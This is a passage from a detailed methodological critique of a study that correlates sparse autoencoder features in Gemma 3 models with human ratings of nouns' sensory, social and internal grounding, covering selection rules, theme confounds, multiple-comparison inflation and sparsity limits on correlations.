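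The method doesn't require the model to predict the right noun, which limits the otherwise sound argument about prediction. After "they have planned a", Gemma might well give *party* a higher probability than *surprise*, and the activations would still count towards *surprise*. The probability that the model gives to each noun would show how often this happens, and calculating it takes almost no extra compute.

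The same vector also carries information about the preceding text, including the last token. In the *surprise* sentence that token is "a", and many of the other contexts probably end in "a" or "the". A feature that responds to articles would be active in all of those contexts. Taking the median would not remove such a feature, because it removes only what is peculiar to a few sentences.

### How easily a feature passes

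The median is very good at removing random activity. The features that Chlapanis and colleagues give as examples come from SAEs with 16,384 features. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs of that width for every layer, with a target of either 10 or 100 active features per token. At 100, the average feature is active on about 0.6 per cent of tokens. If its activity in one sentence were independent of its activity in the others, it would be active in five or more of ten sentences with a probability of roughly

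$$\binom{10}{5} \times 0.0061^5 \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$$

Each layer has about seven million feature-noun pairs, so this kind of luck would hardly ever produce even one non-zero median. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that some of the features they found active for just one noun "fired randomly". That is unlikely for a feature of average activity. A feature active on 10 per cent of tokens could do so, since it would get a non-zero median by luck for about 0.7 nouns out of 426, but McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty to discourage features that are active so often. Nearly every non-zero median must therefore reflect something that a noun's sentences have in common.

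The five-noun rule is a much weaker filter. It does not compare categories, so a feature that is active before every noun passes for all four. Less active features can pass too. Suppose a feature has a non-zero median for a fraction $q$ of nouns, regardless of category. Its chance of reaching five in a category of $n$ nouns is

$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

For the 110 sensorimotor nouns this gives:

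| Share of all nouns with a non-zero median | Chance of becoming a sensorimotor candidate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 7% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 99% |

If each of the 16,384 features in a layer were active for a random 1 per cent of nouns, about 84 of them would become sensorimotor candidates, and about 295 would become candidates for at least one category. A feature with no preference for any category therefore needs only moderate activity to become a candidate. These figures are not estimates of the number of false candidates in Gemma, because real features vary widely in how often they are active.

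### Candidates across the layers

For each layer of Gemma 3 4B, Chlapanis and colleagues counted the features with a non-zero median for at least one noun. There are few of these in the first half of the model. The count is about 1,500 at layer 17, rises to about 3,500 by layer 24 and then levels off. By contrast, the number of candidates rises slightly after layer 15, stays flat, and jumps in the last layer.

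Chlapanis and colleagues take the steep rise to mean that the model starts to determine its next word around its middle layers. Work on the earlier Gemma 2 models fits this interpretation. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from each layer of the 2B and 9B versions and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction favours most in the output. They gave each feature an input score, based on comparing this list with the tokens on which the feature is most active, and an output score, based on how much amplifying the feature makes the listed tokens more likely. Input scores are high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, with both low in between. Layers 17 to 24 of Gemma 3 4B lie at about 50 to 70 per cent of its depth, so the count rises where features in Gemma 2 shift from responding to input tokens to promoting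 output tokens.

Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that most candidates relate more to the theme and context of the sentence than to the choice of a specific word. The flat curve supports this, since the early layers have almost as many candidates as most later ones. If the early layers contain little information about the next word, their candidates can't be responding to it. They probably respond to text the model has already read, such as articles or the topic, and the rule doesn't exclude similar features from the later layers. Counting the candidates that qualify for two or more categories would help show how common such features are.

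### The theme of the sentence

The instruction about themes makes the problem worse. Ten sentences written to fit "auditory perception" will probably mention hearing, noise or silence well before the missing noun. A feature that responds to talk about sound would then be active at the end of most of them, whatever word comes next. To become a sensorimotor candidate, it needs non-zero medians for only five of the ten auditory nouns. The abstract nouns don't provide a useful comparison, because their sentences lack a theme. A feature that is active for social nouns but not for abstract ones may be responding to the category of the noun or to the presence of a theme.

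A feature that follows social topics represents a kind of social meaning, so it would support the claim that Gemma has internal features for such content. It would not show that Gemma draws on the social part of a word's meaning as it prepares to produce that word. Drawing on meaning in this way is closer to what people are thought to do when they list the properties of *friendship*.

Features selected by contrasting two sets of texts often follow superficial cues. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the 100 features that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text without any reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the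 combination. For the remaining features, another language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature met all of the researchers' criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

They also offer a reason why SAEs might favour cues. Write the activity on reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word *wait*, and $g$ stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and the next, spread at random over $k-1$ other directions. Consider an idealised SAE whose directions match these exactly and whose activations carry an L1 penalty $\lambda$. The best code shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smaller ones to zero. The cue sits in a single large coordinate and mostly survives. The rest is divided among many small coordinates, and the squared length that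 it keeps is on average no more than

$$b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 other directions, the cue keeps 64 per cent of its squared length and the rest keeps at most 5.4 per cent. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK and present the model as motivation for their tests, not as a description of real training. Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, but its thresholds could plausibly have the same effect. In the noun sentences, theme vocabulary would be the stable cue, and the many different ways of leading up to a social noun would be the part that gets lost.

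The two methods are similar but measure activation at different positions. Ma and colleagues took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, so a single inserted word could activate the feature directly. Chlapanis and colleagues used only the activation at the last token, which a word like *noise* earlier in the sentence affects only through attention. Their method is therefore less sensitive to stray words, but no less sensitive to a topic that runs through the whole sentence.

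### Selection by weights and output tokens

Other methods choose features without using written sentences. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use only the weights. They multiply a feature's encoder weights by the model's token embeddings to see which input tokens should activate it, and its decoder direction by the output matrix to see which tokens it should promote. They count a feature as semantic if its top tokens pass three tests: their spellings are similar, their embeddings are similar, and the feature's effect is concentrated on few tokens. When the tests are applied to promoted tokens, 24 per cent of features pass in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in the 9B version. The rates are higher in the first and last layers than in the middle.

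In Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng switched off features that had passed, to check that the weights predict real behaviour. They compared the effect on each feature's top token with the effect of switching off a failed feature of similar size. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

This kind of selection uses no text, so a text's theme cannot influence it. But it would be a poor way to find social or sensory features, because the spelling test favours features that promote variants of one word, such as *trust*, *distrust* and *mistrust*. A general social feature might instead promote *neighbour*, *committee* and *tenant*, and would probably fail the test. Finding social or sensory features this way would require removing the test, or at least replacing it with one that checks the promoted tokens against the word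 norms.

Output tokens also matter because what activates a feature often differs from what the feature promotes. Arad and colleagues found that features rarely have both high input scores and high output scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used a language-model agent to describe the input and output sides of 250 features in Gemma 2 2B, and obtained well-supported descriptions of both for 215. The two sides had different meanings in 70.7 per cent of these. Most of the differences were between related meanings, as when a feature active on *tourism* promotes *Malibu* and *Puglia*. One feature is active on *alone* and promotes *horrible*, *disgusting* and *cruel*. Someone sorting features by input might call it social, but the words it promotes are emotional. The exact percentage depends on how a language model and the researchers judged whether two meanings were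 the same, but even a much lower figure would mean that a feature active before social nouns does not necessarily make them more likely.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that output-based descriptions are often more abstract versions of input-based ones, and that combining the two describes a feature more faithfully. That is a good reason to look at both when searching for broad categories such as "social". In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) list searching the text labels of features among common practices. This is quicker still, but the labels usually reflect only a feature's strongest activations.

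### A rule that compares categories

The data that Chlapanis and colleagues already have would support a stricter rule. Suppose a feature has non-zero medians for $K$ of all $N = 426$ nouns, and for $k$ of the $n$ nouns in one category. If category made no difference, $k$ would average $Kn/N$, and the chance of reaching $k$ or more would be

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{n}{j}\binom{N-n}{K-j}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

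A feature would become a candidate only if this chance were very small. Four invented features, all of which pass the five-noun rule for the social category, show the difference:

| Feature | Active for social nouns (of 102) | Active for other nouns (of 324) | Social nouns expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to articles | 102 | 324 | 102 | fails |
| Often active, no preference | 30 | 95 | 29.9 | fails |
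| Prefers social nouns | 30 | 16 | 11.0 | passes |
| Barely active | 5 | 0 | 1.2 | fails |

The barely active feature fails because its chance probability, 0.0007, is above the threshold once the number of tests is taken into account. Four categories and 16,384 features make 65,536 tests per layer, and dividing the usual 0.05 by that number gives a threshold of about 0.0000008. A feature active only for social nouns would have to be active for at least ten of them to pass. This threshold can exclude narrow features. For example, a feature active for all ten auditory nouns and nothing else would just fail the test for the sensorimotor category, so it would be better to test the eleven sensorimotor groups separately as well.

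An even simpler check would be to shuffle the category labels among the nouns and rerun the original five-noun rule. The number of candidates the rule still selects would indicate how many of the original ones could have arisen without any link to a category. This estimate would use the features' actual rates of activity instead of assumed ones.

These tests ignore how strongly a feature responds. Ma and colleagues rank features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation:

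$$d = \frac{\bar{m}_{c} - \bar{m}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here, $\bar{m}_{c}$ would be the average of the feature's medians over the nouns in the category, and $\bar{m}_{\text{other}}$ the average over the remaining nouns. Selecting for a high $d$ would favour features whose activations differ clearly between categories, which are needed for the later comparison with graded human ratings. But Ma and colleagues' results show that even a large contrast may come from a cue.

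Removing the theme confound requires new sentences. The easiest change is to drop the theme instruction for every noun, since Gemini already wrote the abstract nouns' sentences without one. Social nouns would still tend to end sentences about social scenes, so a stronger test would separate the scene from the noun. A sentence about a wedding can end in *chair*, and one about someone walking alone through a forest can end in *neighbour* if he thinks he hears one. A feature that tracks the upcoming noun should be active before *neighbour* and inactive before *chair*, and a feature that tracks the scene should do the opposite.

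## Correlations between single features and human ratings

A candidate feature is active before at least five nouns of one category, but how strongly it activates may be unrelated to how social or sensory people find those nouns. To test this, Chlapanis and colleagues measured every candidate's activation on Troche's 751 nouns, which they had kept out of the search, and correlated the activations with the human ratings on each of the 14 dimensions.

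### Reading the model after the noun

The rating prompts were unsuitable for this. They name a dimension and call for a number, so a feature active at the end of one might simply track the number that the model is about to write. Chlapanis and colleagues used three property-generation prompts instead, two short generic ones and the original instruction to list four properties. They put each noun into each prompt, recorded the candidates' activations at the last position and averaged over the prompts:

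$$\bar a_i(w) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{p=1}^{3} f_i(x_{p,w}), \qquad r_{i,d} = \text{corr}_w\big(\bar a_i(w),\, h_d(w)\big)$$

Here $x_{p,w}$ is the residual-stream vector at the end of prompt $p$ for noun $w$, and $h_d(w)$ is the noun's average human rating on dimension $d$. The best-matching feature for a dimension is the candidate with the highest $r_{i,d}$.

Averaging activations across prompts usually raises their correlation with human ratings, because it cancels some of the variation specific to each prompt. For example, if the activations from each of three prompts have equal variance and correlate at 0.50 with both the ratings and one another, their average correlates with the ratings at $0.50 \times \sqrt{3/(1 + 2 \times 0.50)}$, or about 0.61. Chlapanis and colleagues write that they "average the results". This more naturally means that they averaged the activations, but it could also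 mean that they averaged the three separate correlations, which would give 0.50 in this example.

The test differs from the search in almost every respect:

| | Search for candidates | Test against ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Up to ten sentences per noun, different for every noun | Three prompts, identical except for the noun |
| The noun | Missing, and the model is about to produce it | Already in the prompt |
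| Summary per noun | Median | Mean |
| Human data | Category, from four sets of norms | Graded ratings on Troche's 14 dimensions |

The fixed prompts are a strength because only the noun changes, so any difference between two nouns' readings must come from the nouns themselves. A feature may have become a candidate because it follows the theme of a sentence, but these prompts have no theme that could give it a high correlation.

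A drawback is that the test no longer measures how the model produces the noun. The model has already read *friendship*, and attention has carried information about it to the end of the prompt. A feature that responds to social words the model has read would correlate well with the ratings, even if it never helps the model choose such a word. A feature that is active only before social nouns would fail the test. Features that do well in both settings are probably tied to something fairly general about the nouns, but the correlation measures only how the model responds to a word it has read.

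### Which token the reading comes from

Chlapanis and colleagues describe the position as the final one in the prompt but don't name the token. If they used Gemma's chat format, as they did when Gemma wrote its property lists, the final token is a line break, because the format ends the prompt with a marker that closes the user's turn, another that opens the model's turn, the word "model" and a line break. If they used the instruction without the chat format, the final token is at the end of the instruction's text. In the original prompt, that text ends with the worked example for *sympathy*, whose last property is *sun*.

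The token is the same for every noun in both cases, so it cannot create a correlation, but it does affect what the vector contains. About forty words separate the noun from the end of the original instruction, and the last few include *hug*, *friends* and *joy*. Features for social or emotional content may be active there whatever the noun is, which would reduce the noun's effect on the vector.

The original instruction also tells the model to write the word before its properties. At the end of the prompt, the model is therefore about to write the label "word" or the noun itself, several tokens before the first property. If it goes straight to the noun, the test resembles the search more closely than the table suggests. Reading the features again just before the first property would show whether they are still active when the model generates that property.

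### Results by dimension

Chlapanis and colleagues found features that correlate with each of the 14 dimensions. For most dimensions, the best feature reached an $r$ between 0.6 and 0.8. The human ceiling, which is the correlation a second panel of people would achieve, ranges from about 0.75 to 0.96 across dimensions, so a correlation of 0.6 is between 63 and 80 per cent of the ceiling. These correlations are high for single features that nobody trained to predict ratings, but choosing the best of many features inflates them, and the size of that effect needs separate treatment.

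Space, quantity and time, the three magnitude dimensions, had weaker matches. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that this may be because they are more abstract. The search may also have contributed, because none of its noun categories covered magnitude. A feature for time or quantity could therefore become a candidate only if it was active before nouns chosen for some other reason. But the models' own ratings are also weaker on magnitude than on social or internal content, which suggests that the search does not fully explain the weaker matches. Adding nouns such as *decade* and *dozen* to the search would help distinguish between the two explanations.

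Some features correlate with human ratings more strongly than the same model's explicit ratings do. In the 4B model, any feature with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 would match human ratings better than the explicit ratings do on the social and motor scales. In the 12B model, the explicit social ratings have correlations above 0.8, but the explicit sensory ratings correlate weakly, so features are most likely to have an advantage on the sensory scales.

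The sensory result matters most for the 4B model, whose explicit sensory ratings were useless. Its features suggest that the model has at least some graded information about the senses when it reads a noun, but that the rating prompt does not elicit it.

### Five features open to inspection

Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up individual SAE features. Chlapanis and colleagues list one feature from it for each kind of grounding dimension, all from Gemma 3 4B and SAEs with 16,384 features. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the feature descriptions. The last column gives the model's explicit rating score for comparison.

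| Dimension | Layer and feature | $r$ | Automatic description | Explicit ratings, $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 22, no. 193 | 0.575 | Edible foods, taste and the mouth | −0.086 (five scales) |
| Self-motion | 29, no. 132 | 0.426 | Forceful or momentous events and qualities | 0.491 |
| Internal | 29, no. 472 | 0.647 | Emotional and motivational states, positive and negative | 0.588 (four scales) |
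| Social | 22, no. 166 | 0.375 | Family and kinship | 0.580 |
| Time | 29, no. 733 | 0.373 | Value-laden outcomes, advantages and setbacks | 0.391 (three magnitude scales) |

Only the sensory and internal features have higher correlations than the explicit scores, and those two comparisons are rough because the explicit scores are averages over several scales, while Chlapanis and colleagues do not say whether they correlated the features with one scale or with several combined. A food feature, for example, could correlate well with the taste and smell scale but only weakly with the sound scale.

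The internal feature matches its dimension most closely. Its description covers feelings of both kinds as well as motivation, and its correlation with human ratings is the highest of the five ($r$ = 0.647). Even so, a linear fit to the feature's activations explains about 42 per cent of the variation in those ratings. For the social and time features, it explains about 14 per cent.

Food and kinship fit their dimensions but cover only a part of each. A narrow feature can still correlate well with a broad scale, as an invented example with eight nouns shows:

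| Noun | Human social rating | Kinship feature |
|---|---|---|
| mother | 7 | 4 |
| friendship | 7 | 0 |
| cousin | 6 | 4 |
| committee | 5 | 0 |
| table | 3 | 0 |
| cloud | 2 | 0 |
| gravel | 1 | 0 |
| theory | 1 | 0 |

The correlation is $20/\sqrt{24 \times 46}$, or about 0.60, even though the feature has the same activation for *friendship* as for *gravel*, because the few nouns that activate it are all highly social. Family words would make up much less than a quarter of 751 nouns, so a real kinship feature should have a lower correlation, and 0.375 is about what one might expect. Such a feature can fairly be called "social" only in the sense that kinship is one kind of social meaning.

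In the wider SAEs that Google recommends for most uses, the food feature might split into separate features for fruit, meat and drinks, each correlated more weakly with the sensory ratings. The smallest SAE may well be the better choice for broad dimensions.

The other two features are harder to accept as matches. A description of forceful events fits *explosion* as well as *sprint*, and an explosion is not something people do with their own bodies. "Advantages and setbacks" has even less to do with time and sounds much closer to polarity, another of the 14 dimensions, which belongs to the internal group.

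One possible reason is how the features were matched to dimensions. The feature that correlates most strongly with time may correlate even more strongly with another dimension. It could correlate at 0.373 with time and at 0.5 with polarity, and still be chosen for time if every other available feature had a lower correlation with time. Listing each feature's correlation with all 14 dimensions would settle this, and Chlapanis and colleagues must have computed these correlations to find the best matches.

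### What the descriptions rest on

The descriptions may be incomplete even where they fit, because Claude based them on activations in the study's own dataset of nouns and sentences. That dataset would not show whether a feature is also active on computer code or legal boilerplate. Neuronpedia draws its examples from a broader set of 238,145 chat texts of 512 tokens each, about 122 million tokens in all.

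Chlapanis and colleagues looked at the strongest examples on the website. They report that the features are generally active on words related to their dimensions, but some are also active on unrelated words. They take this as a sign that the features reflect broader patterns of meaning rather than clean categories.

Neuronpedia lists the tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses most. For feature 194 at layer 22, the promoted tokens include *conservatives*, *appropriations*, *economists* and *zoning*, which suggests politics and public administration. Chlapanis and colleagues instead focused on the tokens that the model scores highest immediately after the feature is active. That suits a study of what the model writes next, but those scores depend on the whole residual-stream vector. After a sentence about a family dinner, the model will give family words high scores whether or not feature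 166 contributes anything.

A description of a feature is more convincing if it predicts where the feature will be active. McDougall and colleagues test this by giving a language model texts that activate a feature and texts that don't, and asking for an explanation. They then give the language model the explanation and a shuffled set of texts, and ask it to pick out the ones that activate the feature. Chlapanis and colleagues report no score on such a test for their five descriptions. Neuronpedia also shows no score for some of its own labels, such as the automatic label "simplified explanations and code documentation" for a feature at layer 17.

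### Why the strongest features are missing

The five features are the best that Chlapanis and colleagues could find on Neuronpedia, which is not the same as the best they found. The website covers only four of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, and the strongest features are often in the others. If they were spread evenly over the layers, about 12 per cent would be open to inspection. (Chlapanis and colleagues give the four layers as 9, 16, 22 and 29, but the second should be 17, as in Google's release.)

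This explains why the listed correlations are mostly below the range of 0.6 to 0.8. It also means that the features readers can easily look up mostly have modest correlations, and few of the highly correlated features are among them. Chlapanis and colleagues add that most of the highly correlated features have no obvious meaning. The table includes "food" and "kinship", but nothing in the paper supports the idea that features with stronger correlations represent such categories more clearly.

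Anyone checking the five features needs to load the right SAE, because feature 193 in one SAE is not the same unit as feature 193 in another. The Neuronpedia pages for layers 22 and 29 use medium-sparsity SAEs, with 30 to 60 features active per token. McDougall and colleagues trained that version only at the four selected layers. The SAEs that cover every layer come in a sparser and a denser version.

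All five features are numbered below 734, although each SAE has 16,384 features. Five features drawn at random would all have numbers this low only about twice in ten million draws. The likely cause is Matryoshka training, which McDougall and colleagues used for these SAEs. This method trains the first units in the list to reconstruct the vector without the rest, so common, general content tends to end up in low-numbered features. Feature 194 fits this pattern, as it is active on 4.5 per cent of tokens, at least 12 times the average for an SAE of this kind.

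Among the features shown here, those that best follow human ratings probably belong to the more general and more active part of the SAE. This makes sense because a feature must respond to many nouns before its strength can follow a graded scale, and the five-noun rule already favours active features. Being general and active may also help explain why these features have blurred meanings. McDougall and colleagues found that features that are active more often tend to be slightly harder to interpret, although they measured this on the base version of the 1B model.

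### How far the authors go

Chlapanis and colleagues studied two models from one family, because few recent models have good SAEs and extending the analysis takes substantial resources. None of the inspected features comes from the 12B model, which narrows the evidence further. The researchers call the SAE results exploratory evidence that complements the behavioural experiments, and they avoid using them to make strong claims about the models' inner workings. In their view, the features follow human judgements "to some extent" but are not complete or fully human-like representations.

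They also distinguish between tracking a dimension of human ratings and having the experience that the dimension describes. One prominent theory of grounded cognition holds that understanding a word requires an inner simulation of physical experience, and they leave open whether a language model has any circuit that could do this. A feature that is active for *lemon* and *bread* is not evidence of such a circuit, because a model could learn from text alone which words are about food.

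The paper's conclusion is stronger than these limits allow. It describes the features as "selective" for the categories and treats them as evidence that the models encode grounding structure internally. The second claim is reasonable if "structure" means information that correlates with human ratings. But "selective" is too strong, because the paper itself says the features do not encode sensory, internal or social experience exclusively.

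## How selection, sparsity and overlapping ratings affect a correlation

A correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings would be strong for a feature chosen in advance, but Chlapanis and colleagues took the best of many candidates for each dimension. The sparsity of the features and the overlap among the human scales also affect how large a correlation can get and what it means.

### The best of many features

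If a feature is unrelated to a scale, its correlation over $n$ words scatters around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.037 for 751 words. Among 10,000 such features, the largest correlation in either direction will typically be about four standard deviations from zero, or 0.15. The narrowest residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 3 4B have 557,056 features over all 34 layers, and testing all of them on all 14 dimensions would raise this only to about 0.2. With just 20 words, the best of 10,000 unrelated features would reach about 0.77. The number of words therefore matters far more than the number of features, and picking the best of many unrelated features can't produce a correlation of 0.6 with 751 words.

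The calculation assumes that no handful of words dominates the result, which is often untrue of SAE features. If a feature is equally active for $k$ words and silent for the rest, its correlation is

$$r = \bar z\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average distance of those $k$ words' ratings from the overall mean, in standard deviations. Take an invented taste scale on which 60 of the 751 nouns, all foods, lie three standard deviations above the mean. A feature active for five random nouns has a chance of about 0.000003 of landing on five foods, and its correlation would then be 0.25. Among 10,000 such features, the chance that at least one does this is about 3 per cent. The calculation for well-behaved features makes the same event hundreds of thousands of times rarer.

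Still, 0.25 is well below 0.6, and a feature active for only one of the foods would reach just 0.11, so a few extreme activations are unlikely to explain the reported values. Spearman's correlation, which uses the rank order of the words instead of their exact values, would be an easy check. Chlapanis and colleagues used it for the models' ratings and property lists, but report only Pearson correlations for the features.

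A more serious problem is that the words are not independent. When Troche and colleagues grouped their nouns by ratings, 16 clusters fitted the data best. The clusters included natural kinds such as *lizard* and *pigeon*, tools such as *knife* and *cup*, and positive feelings such as *love* and *hope*. A feature that responds to one tool probably responds to others, and tools also get similar ratings. In the extreme case, where activations and ratings differed only between clusters, there would be 16 data points instead of 751, and the best of many arbitrary features could correlate above 0.77 with a scale. Real features and ratings also vary within clusters, so the chance level lies between 0.15 and 0.77. Almost any feature that sorts nouns by meaning will correlate with some scale, which is one reason to run the same search on randomised SAEs.

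### Choosing on some words and testing on others

Selecting the feature with the highest correlation also inflates correlations that are real. Suppose 100 features would each correlate with a scale at 0.55 if researchers could test them on unlimited similar nouns. With 751 nouns, each measured correlation would typically differ from 0.55 by about 0.025, and if these errors were independent, the highest of the 100 would be about 0.61. In practice, the inflation would probably be smaller, because the features are all tested on the same nouns and ratings and so share some of their error.

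The remedy is to choose the feature on half the nouns and report its correlation on the rest. In the invented example, smaller samples are noisier, so the chosen feature would score about 0.64 on the 375 nouns used to choose it, but it would average 0.55 on the other 376. Keeping each cluster whole would be better still, because a random split can put *knife* in one half and *cup* in the other, and a feature that merely responds to tools would then score well on both halves.

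Chlapanis and colleagues describe no such split. They kept Troche's ratings out of the search for candidates, but they chose the best feature for each dimension on the same 751 nouns for which they report its correlation. They also report no check for nouns that appear in both the search and the test. The search used other databases, but the largest of these almost certainly include most of the 751 nouns. Troche's nouns include *love* and *grief*, for example, which are the kind of word that a search for exciting and pleasant or unpleasant nouns would select.

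Shared nouns would probably have a limited effect on the correlations, since the feature search ignores graded ratings and uses different prompts. But it is easy to remove those nouns and recompute the correlations, and to repeat the feature selection on half the nouns.

### Thousands of features against one rating

Some features match people better than the model's own answers do, but this finding comes from an unequal comparison. The feature chosen for each dimension is the best match among thousands, while the explicit ratings come from a single wording of the question.

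Choosing the best of many question wordings would give the model's ratings the same advantage. Suppose the ratings correlate with people's at 0.60 on average over 50 wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between wordings. The best of the 50 would then correlate at about 0.71. A fair test would choose both the feature and the wording using half of the nouns, then compare their correlations with people's ratings on the other half.

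Whether selection could explain a feature's lead over the model's ratings depends on the size of the lead. The inspected internal-state feature of Gemma 3 4B correlates with people's ratings at 0.647, compared with 0.588 for the model's ratings, and selection alone could produce a difference of 0.06. For the food feature, the correlations are 0.575 and −0.086, a gap too large for any plausible inflation to explain. However, that gap is due more to the model's poor ratings than to the feature. Qwen3 8B's sensory ratings correlate with people's at 0.807, which is about as high as the best features of either Gemma model on any dimension. The sensory result therefore does not support a general claim that features are more human-like than answers.

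### What sparsity allows

Selection pushes correlations up, whereas sparsity limits how high they can go. Let $p$ be the share of nouns for which a feature is active, and suppose that the ratings follow a normal distribution and that the feature is active for exactly the highest-rated nouns. At best, its activation rises in a perfect straight line with the rating among those nouns. It is zero for all the others, so it cannot reflect any of the differences between them. The highest possible correlation is then

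$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{p + z\,\phi(z) + \frac{\phi(z)^2}{1-p}}$$

where $z$ is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, that a share $p$ of the ratings exceed, and $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. For $p = 0.10$, $z$ is 1.28 and $\phi(z)$ is 0.175, which gives 0.60. A feature that is simply on or off has a slightly lower limit, $\phi(z)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$:

| Share of nouns for which the feature is active | Number out of 751 | Highest $r$, on or off | Highest $r$, graded |
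|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 150 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 225 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 376 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A feature must be active for at least 17 per cent of the nouns to reach a correlation of 0.7, and for about 29 per cent to reach 0.8, so it can't be a narrow feature for kinship or fruit. Real features with these correlations are probably active for many more nouns, because these minimums are for a feature with no errors.

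The limit is looser for scales with a few high values and many low ones. If a tenth of the words scored 5 for taste and the rest scored 2, a feature equally active for just that tenth would correlate perfectly with the scale. Troche's smell and taste scale has a somewhat similar distribution. Its cluster of natural kinds averages 4.7, while seven of the 16 clusters average below 2. The food feature could therefore be fairly narrow and still have a correlation of 0.575. The same correlation with a scale that has more evenly spread ratings, as thought or time may have, would suggest a broad feature.

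The limit also covers only nouns in three fixed prompts. A feature could be active for 30 per cent of the nouns at the end of a prompt about associations and for 1 per cent of tokens in ordinary text, so its activity in ordinary text has to be measured separately.

### Features that are active much of the time

Some SAE features are active very often, and researchers have disagreed about whether these dense features are flaws of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. At layer 25, they removed the directions of all the dense features from the model's vectors. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense features. Removing the same number of ordinary directions did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the residual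 stream itself.

That is some reason to take broad features seriously in comparisons with word ratings. But many of the dense features that Sun and colleagues could identify have little to do with meaning. In the early layers, some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than to words like *the* and *in*. Dense features in the middle layers are more conceptual, and those in the last layers help control the output. At layer 25, a fifth of the dense features promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter.

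The number of dense features rises in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B. A similar rise could explain the jump in candidates that Chlapanis and colleagues found in the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, since output features with no category preference can also pass the five-noun rule.

Dense features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, active on opposite sides of a line. If a model represented concreteness along such a line, one feature would be active for *tomato* and zero for *assumption*, and the other would do the reverse. Each feature would miss the differences among words for which it is zero, so subtracting one activation from the other should match human ratings better than either feature alone. A search that keeps only the single best feature does not test this combination.

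Some dense features in the middle layers seem to change meaning with the text. One pair of features at layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A correlation measured with three prompts may not carry over to other contexts if it comes from such a feature. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

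It is unclear how common such features are in Gemma Scope 2, because its training penalises features that are active too often. The penalty may have split a signal that is always present in the model into several features that are active less often, each with a lower correlation than the whole signal would have.

### Fourteen scales, three factors

Troche's 14 dimensions are far from independent. Troche and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying variables that account for the correlations among many scales. Three were enough:

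| Factor | Scales and their loadings |
|---|---|
| Endogenous (from within) | Emotion 0.88, polarity 0.86, social 0.76, morality 0.76, self-motion 0.76, thought 0.74 |
| Exogenous (from outside) | Colour 0.82, smell and taste 0.81, touch 0.81, visual form 0.77, sound 0.55 |
| Magnitude | Space 0.85, quantity 0.60, time 0.56 |

A loading is the correlation between a scale and a factor. The factors are uncorrelated with one another, so multiplying two loadings on the same factor gives the correlation that two scales owe to it. For emotion and self-motion this is $0.88 \times 0.76$, or about 0.67. (The published table omits small loadings on the other factors, so the full correlation may differ a little.)

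Self-motion surprisingly belongs with emotion and morality rather than with the senses, which may explain an odd match in Gemma 3 4B, where a feature for forceful events correlates with self-motion at 0.426. The listed internal-state feature correlates with emotion at 0.647, and emotion correlates with self-motion at 0.67. A feature with the same correlation with emotion, and no further connection with movement, would correlate with self-motion at $0.647 \times 0.67$, or 0.43. A feature for emotional force could therefore match the self-motion scale as well as the forceful-events feature does without representing movement.

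Finding a feature for each of 14 dimensions is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because three broad features, one per factor, would correlate to some degree with every scale.

### Concreteness and word frequency

Concreteness also connects the factors. Troche and colleagues found that concrete words score higher on the exogenous factor and abstract words on the endogenous one. A feature that responds only to concreteness would therefore correlate with colour, touch and visual form, and one that responds only to abstractness would correlate with thought and morality.

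Partial correlation estimates what is left of the relation between a feature $f$ and a scale $s$ once a third variable $c$ has accounted for its share:

$$r_{fs\cdot c} = \frac{r_{fs} - r_{fc}\,r_{sc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{fc}^2)(1-r_{sc}^2)}}$$

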